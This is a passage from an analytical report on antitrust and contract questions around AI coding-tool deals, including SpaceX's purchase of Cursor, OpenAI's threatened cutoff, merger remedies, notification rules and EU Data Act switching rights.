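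That reasoning would not apply equally to later deals. If most of Groq's staff did leave, its deal looks more like Inflection's, and the outcome would depend on how much business Groq did in Germany. Windsurf probably had many German users, but Google hired only about forty of its people and left the product and customers behind, so the Bundeskartellamt might not have considered that deal a merger.

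## Remedies and proposed rule changes

SpaceX bought Cursor without making any public promise to a competition authority. If officials had been worried about the deal, they could have tried to stop it or accepted conditions in return for letting it close. In the United States, the Justice Department puts conditions in a consent decree, a settlement that a federal judge has to approve, while the FTC issues its own order. The European Commission and Britain's CMA can prohibit a deal or attach conditions without going to court first. But conditions bind only the merging companies, so they would not have applied to OpenAI, which threatened to cut Cursor off.

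### Conditions that could have applied to Cursor

| Condition | What it would have changed | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Block the deal | Cursor stays independent, and OpenAI has no change of control to act on | Cursor's owners lose a $60 billion sale, and SpaceX owes Cursor $4 billion |
| Sell a unit | Almost nothing, since the only overlap was SpaceX's little-used terminal tool | A new owner has to make the unit work alone |
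| Keep supplying Grok to rival tools | Little, since SpaceX already sells Grok through its API | SpaceX cannot keep its best model for its own tool |
| Keep offering rivals' models | Possibly the October plans, which stopped including other labs' models | Rival labs can raise their prices, knowing that SpaceX has to buy |
| Equal treatment in defaults and charges | Companies could use the router without enabling Grok, and the surcharge would apply to every model or none | Someone has to decide what counts as equal |
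| A wall around rivals' data | OpenAI's and Anthropic's answers stay out of Grok's training | Constant checking, and SpaceX loses some of the data it wanted |

Blocking the deal probably would not have kept Cursor's data away from Grok, because the companies built Grok 4.5 and 4.6 under a supply contract before the purchase closed. Stoller (2026) makes the general case for blocking mergers in *The Case Against Negotiating ‘Concessions’ in a Paramount-Warner Deal*, a paper for the American Economic Liberties Project, which campaigns against monopolies. He argues that companies merge to gain market power and so have little reason to keep promises that would preserve competition. He also says that officials lack the staff to check compliance with the hundreds of decrees already in force, and that customers fear retaliation if they complain.

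According to Mahan and Sanford's *Non-Structural Remedies*, American agencies have long preferred requiring the sale of a unit to accepting promises about conduct, because a sale is relatively clean and needs little supervision. A sale suits mergers between competitors better than purchases of a customer or supplier. Stainless is an exception, because an authority could have required Anthropic to sell the hosted generator instead of closing it, and OpenAI and Google would have kept their automatic updates. A sale can still fail if the new owner is weak. When Hertz bought a rival car-rental company in 2012, the FTC made the companies sell the Advantage brand. Stoller reports that Advantage went bankrupt within four months and that Hertz bought back many of its locations.

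A duty to supply models would matter more for a lab whose models are in greater demand than Grok. If OpenAI had completed its purchase of Windsurf in 2025, an authority could have made OpenAI keep selling GPT models to Cursor, but it could not have used that merger to make Anthropic keep selling Claude to Windsurf.

A duty to offer rivals' models needs a way to settle the price. Otherwise SpaceX could offer Claude at a price nobody would pay, or Anthropic could demand too much for it. In television, authorities have sent price disputes to an arbitrator. That works tolerably for a channel sold under a multi-year contract, but labs release new models every few months and often change their prices.

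The data wall is the condition most likely to have affected OpenAI's decision in August. OpenAI feared that SpaceX would break its terms, and a company that breaks a court decree risks contempt proceedings as well as a contract claim. But the wall could have affected the decision only if officials had known about the concern before the deal closed and OpenAI had believed they could enforce the wall. In December OpenAI accepted protections that the companies negotiated themselves.

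### How earlier promises fared

The Justice Department relied on promises about the merged companies' conduct in three large mergers in 2010 and 2011. American Antitrust Institute (2011) lists the tools the department used: access to inputs, equal treatment, internal firewalls, arbitration, and bans on retaliation.

Live Nation, a concert promoter, merged with the ticket seller Ticketmaster in 2010. The consent decree that settled the merger review barred the company from retaliating against venues that used other ticket sellers and from forcing venues to buy promotion and ticketing together. The company also had to keep its ticketing data out of its promotion business or share the data with rivals, according to *Behavioral Remedies in U.S. Merger Settlements* (2020). Varney, who reached the settlement as head of the Antitrust Division, defended it two months later in *The TicketMaster/Live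 Nation Merger Review And Consent Decree In Perspective* (2010).

By 2020 the Justice Department was telling the court that Live Nation had broken the decree. The department's motion included accounts of threats and retaliation from six anonymous venue operators (American Antitrust Institute, 2020). It sued to break up the company in 2024. In March 2026 it settled, letting Live Nation keep Ticketmaster on terms that included a $280 million fund, a 15% cap on service fees and eight more years of the decree. Many states continued the case and won in April, according to Associated Press' *Ticketmaster and Live Nation had monopoly over big concert venues, jury finds* (2026). The jury estimated the overcharge at $1.72 a ticket (Music Business Worldwide, *Live Nation and Ticketmaster lose antitrust trial*). A breakup is still possible, but Crowell & Moring expects appeals to take years (*After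 the Verdict*, 2026).

Google's 2011 purchase of ITA is closer to a lab buying a coding tool. Travel sites used ITA's software to search for flights, and Google was about to compete with those sites. Under a five-year decree, Google promised to keep licensing the software on fair terms and to keep the travel sites' information from its own flight service. Stoller writes that Google cut off small booking companies within those five years, but Google closed its flight-search API for small developers in April 2018, about a year and a half after the decree expired. Going by those dates, Google kept its promise until it expired, so the remedy failed in a different way from Live Nation's.

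The scope of a promise matters as much as its length. The Justice Department accepted conditions when Comcast took over NBC Universal but refused similar ones from AT&T and Time Warner, according to Coleman and Weiskopf (2020), and then lost in court. AT&T's arbitration offer covered Time Warner's Turner channels but not HBO, which disappeared from the rival satellite service Dish later in 2018. Similarly, a promise that OpenAI would keep its existing models in Cursor would not have covered Astra.

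Stoller also cites the economist John Kwoka, whose review of studies of completed mergers found that prices rose by an average of 12.81% after mergers with conduct conditions and 6.11% after mergers that required a sale. This is weak evidence that the type of condition made the difference, because officials may use the two types in different kinds of deals. Two FTC economists, Michael Vita and David Osinski, also criticized the review for relying on few mergers. By contrast, the cable television study by Crawford and colleagues found that mergers lowered prices when effective access rules were in place, though those rules applied to the whole industry and were backed by a regulator.

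JD Supra's *Live Nation Antitrust Settlement* argues that promises tend to fail where a company's power is most entrenched, because the company has the resources to work around them. If so, conditions on SpaceX would have been more likely to work than those on Live Nation, but also less necessary, because programmers can leave Grok Build for several popular tools.

Defaults are especially hard to police. In 2009 Microsoft promised the European Commission that it would show Windows users a choice of web browsers. A version of Windows omitted that choice for about fourteen months between 2011 and 2012, and more than 15 million users never saw it. The Commission fined Microsoft €561 million in 2013. If officials took more than a year to deal with a missing screen, they would have trouble detecting a router that slightly favors Grok.

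### Notification and disclosure

The FTC could require merger notification for licence-and-hire deals without a new law. It writes the detailed filing rules with the Justice Department's agreement, and in 2013 it required drug companies to report certain exclusive patent licences. The industry sued, and a federal appeals court upheld the rule in 2015. A similar rule could treat a non-exclusive licence as a purchase when the buyer also hires the founders or a large part of the technical staff.

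Under such a rule, Nvidia would have had to report its Groq deal to officials and wait, so they could have examined it before the engineers moved. Google would have had to do the same with Windsurf. That delay could have done serious harm, because Cognition might have made no offer for the rest of the company during the review, or the leaders might have left anyway. Founders and their investors have the most to lose from a delay. Senators Ron Wyden, Elizabeth Warren and Peter Welch asked both agencies in 2024 to scrutinize such deals.

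Small purchases pose the same problem. Hoppe (2026) writes in *Can Your Deal Withstand Heightened FTC and DOJ “Killer Acquisition” Scrutiny?* that the American agencies increasingly suspect some buyers of AI start-ups of wanting to neutralize a competitor. Congress could give the agencies a call-in power like Italy's, which would have let them question the Stainless deal before Anthropic closed it. A call-in power would be less burdensome than a lower filing threshold because it affects only the deals officials choose, but buyers of small companies could no longer be sure they were free to close.

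Europe already has a stricter rule for a few companies. The Digital Markets Act requires firms that the European Commission has designated as gatekeepers, including Google, Amazon and Microsoft, to tell it about every planned merger in the digital sector, however small. The rule does not cover SpaceX, OpenAI or Anthropic, and it does not require the Commission's approval.

Only Congress could extend the filing duty to non-voting stakes such as Google's and Amazon's shares in Anthropic, but the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) could require more disclosure. Accounting rules make a listed company report any customer that supplies at least 10% of its revenue, but the company does not have to name the customer, so SpaceX could disclose one as "Customer B". The SEC could require the name, along with any shares or convertible loans that the seller holds in the customer. It could also base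 the related-party rules on economic interest instead of votes, which would bring Google and Amazon into the related-party sections of Anthropic's reports.

Disclosure would let investors separate Amazon's sales to a company it finances from its other cloud sales. Competitors could use the disclosed information about prices and capacity, but that harm seems small now that Anthropic has published the minimum payments in its largest contracts. Disclosure would not change how a stake weakens competition, but it would make the effect easier to estimate.

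American law already bars one person from serving as a director or officer of two competing companies above a modest size. The ban does not affect Google's investment in Anthropic, because Google has no board seat there. Microsoft had a non-voting observer on OpenAI's board, which the ban does not clearly cover, and gave up the seat in July 2024 while authorities were examining the partnership. Congress could extend the ban to observers. This would burden companies very little, but a cloud supplier would still learn a lab's plans from the lab's orders for computing.

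### When the supplier is dominant

Competition law also applies to companies that have not merged. American courts generally let even a monopolist choose its customers. The main exception comes from *Aspen Skiing* (1985). In that case, the Supreme Court upheld a verdict against a ski company that had ended a profitable joint ticket with a smaller rival. In *Trinko* (2004) the Court described *Aspen Skiing* as near the outer limit of liability.

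OpenAI's notice to Cursor resembles *Aspen Skiing* in that it would have ended a voluntary arrangement that had lasted nearly four years. But OpenAI had no monopoly, since programmers could choose Claude in Cursor instead.

European law is less favorable to suppliers. Under the traditional test, from the 1998 *Bronner* judgment, a dominant company's refusal to supply is unlawful only if the rival cannot do without the input, the refusal would eliminate competition, and the supplier has no good reason. In February 2025 the Court of Justice relaxed this test in a case about Google, which had kept an app for charging electric cars off its Android Auto system. The Court held that the refusal could be unlawful even if the app could survive without Android Auto, because Google had built that system for other companies to use.

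Labs also build their APIs for others to use, so a dominant lab might face the easier test. Anthropic is the lab most likely to be found dominant. European courts usually presume that a company with more than half of a market is dominant, and PitchBook puts Claude Code's share of enterprise coding just above half. Anthropic could answer that customers leave easily and that the relevant market for models is much wider. It could also defend a refusal to give access on grounds of security or scarce capacity. The Android Auto judgment came more than six years after the app's maker first asked for access, so a toolmaker in Windsurf's position would probably not survive long enough to win.

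The Digital Markets Act sets rules in advance to avoid such delays. Tech Policy Press' *Can the Digital Markets Act Free Users' Data in the AI Age?* explains that gatekeepers may not use their business customers' private data to compete with them, and must let users move their data continuously and in real time. If these duties covered Grok Build, they would protect rival labs' data and help teams move their stored sessions. But a company usually needs a service with at least 45 million monthly EU users to count as a gatekeeper, far more than any coding tool is likely to have. In 2024 the Commission decided that even X, which SpaceX now owns, was not a gatekeeper.

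### Do EU switching rules protect a customer whose supplier leaves?

When OpenAI announced its decision in August, Constantin said that Europe's cloud switching rules help customers who leave a provider but not those whose provider drops them. The rules are in the Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, and the text on EUR-Lex mostly supports her.

The EU Data Act covers "data processing services", a legal term for cloud computing. Gauci argues in *The EU Data Act and Generative AI* that a model API sold by the token fits the definition, because the customer is in substance buying computing power. The Commission's guidance excludes some online services, such as music streaming, and no court has settled the question for AI.

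If the Act applies, a customer can ask to switch with no more than two months' notice. This request starts a process in which the provider must keep the service running for a transition of up to 30 days after the notice period, which the customer may extend once. The customer then has at least 30 days to retrieve its data. Jurainfo notes that the two-month notice is part of the switching process and is not a general right to end a contract. It also does not oblige a provider to keep selling.

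A customer might try to use these switching rights to delay a shutoff. If a European toolmaker had received OpenAI's notice on 28 August and asked to switch that day, the two months' notice and 30-day transition would have run until 27 November, about two weeks past the planned shutoff. The Act does not settle whether such a request extends a contract that the provider has already ended. Cursor could not have tried this because the rules protect customers in the EU and its company is American. Switching rights also help a customer move its data, but a toolmaker in this position loses access to the model.

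Article 13 of the Act comes closer to filling the gap. It presumes that a contract term is unfair if it lets one side end the contract at unreasonably short notice, taking into account whether the other side can find a comparable service. Mondaq's *Managing SaaS Contracts Under the EU Data Act* interprets this as barring software companies from cancelling at short notice without giving customers a way out. But the article covers only terms about data that one side imposed after the other tried to negotiate, and it makes an exception for serious grounds. Cursor had a custom contract, and OpenAI would have argued that SpaceX's record was a serious ground. Anthropic gave Windsurf less than a week's notice, which looks much more unreasonable, but that was before the Act applied.

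European rules also require financial firms to include a transition period in important technology contracts, during which the supplier keeps providing the service, according to Hannes Snellman. A bank could hold the maker of a coding tool to such a period, though the maker might be unable to comply if a lab stopped supplying its models. In France, a company that abruptly ends an established business relationship can owe damages unless it gives written notice that reflects how long the relationship lasted. Courts often set this at roughly a month of notice for each year, which for OpenAI and Cursor would be almost four months instead of 76 days. The remedy is usually money, and a supplier owes no notice to a partner that has seriously broken the contract.

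The EU's platform-to-business regulation also requires online platforms to give 30 days' notice and reasons before dropping a business. It protects companies that sell to consumers through a platform, so it probably does not cover an API. The Commission wants to repeal the regulation as part of its "Digital Omnibus" package, which would also exempt some smaller companies from the switching rules, according to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*. A draft European Parliament committee opinion (2026) recommends keeping the safeguards against unfair suspension and warns against broad switching exemptions.

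Software companies have lobbied in the other direction. France Digitale's *Data Act What impact on European SaaS startups and scaleups* (2025) asks the EU to exempt independent software firms, and Point Nine's *The Right to Switch under the EU Data Act* objects to the requirement to write the switching right into every contract, including old ones. The governments' July compromise text would have expressly allowed early-termination penalties in fixed-term contracts, according to Greenberg Traurig's *EU Digital Omnibus Package Proposes Amendments to Data Act*. The main proposals therefore adjust what customers owe when they leave a supplier, but do little for customers whose supplier stops serving them.

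### The case against intervention

Investors fund toolmakers partly because a larger company may buy them. If a start-up has a one-in-ten chance of a $1 billion sale, its investors can justify spending up to $100 million. If merger rules stop one such sale in five, that limit falls to $80 million, and some tools never get built. The loss is smaller if buyers other than labs would pay nearly as much, though the price Cognition paid for Windsurf suggests they may not.

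The market is also changing too fast for conditions that last five or ten years. Officials who wrote rules for Cursor in June 2026 would have been protecting customers from a tool whose share of developers was already falling. This argument is strongest against detailed rules on defaults and prices, and weaker against a firewall around rivals' data, which would be worth having whichever tool was popular.

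A duty to supply could have forced OpenAI to send its strongest models to a firm it did not trust. The usual answer is an exception for customers who break the terms. But copying is hard to prove, so a lab would have to either keep supplying a customer it suspected or cut it off and defend itself in court. Labs might respond by refusing to supply toolmakers in the first place. OpenAI's dispute with SpaceX also ended in about three months, with no reported involvement by any regulator.

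A duty to give notice would interfere less than a duty to supply, because the lab could still choose its customers. If a law had required six months' notice, with an exception for proven breaches and security threats, Windsurf would have had until about the end of 2025 to replace Claude, and Cursor would have kept OpenAI's models until late February 2027. The law would also have to cover new models, or a lab could do as OpenAI did and withhold the one customers want most.

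### What buyers can get by contract

A toolmaker can ask a lab for a long notice period, access to new models during that period, and a change-of-control clause that applies only to named competitors. In return, it could offer an independent audit of how it stores the model's answers. A toolmaker of Cursor's size can negotiate these points, but a small one usually has to accept standard terms. An acquirer can refuse to close until the target's main suppliers waive their right to end their contracts. SpaceX would have avoided the August dispute that way, but OpenAI could then have demanded a high price for its consent.

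Companies that buy coding tools can protect themselves against several of the events of 2026:

| Clause | What it would have covered |
|---|---|
| Leave without penalty if the tool changes owner | SpaceX's purchase of Cursor in August |
| Refund if a named lab's models disappear | OpenAI's planned shutoff on 12 November |
| Fixed allowances and surcharges for the whole term | Smaller allowances, as with Copilot in September |
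| Right to connect the company's own model accounts | Plans that leave out bring-your-own-key |
| No training on the company's code, including by a new owner | Cursor's "our models" coming to include Grok |

The EU's model cloud clauses can serve as a starting point. The European Commission (2025) approved the content of a draft in November 2025, with formal adoption to follow. According to Taylor Wessing, one module bars providers from making most changes without the customer's agreement. But the clauses are voluntary and leave the cost of switching blank. Taylor Wessing expected slow uptake because the clauses favor customers.

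A shorter contract may be simpler than any of these clauses. Suppose a tool costs a company $150 a month for each of fifty programmers, or $90,000 a year, and the toolmaker charges 10% more for a contract the company can end in any month. If the company stays all year, it pays $9,000 more. If it leaves after six months, it pays $49,500 instead of $90,000. The monthly contract is cheaper on average if the chance of leaving halfway through the year is above about 18%.
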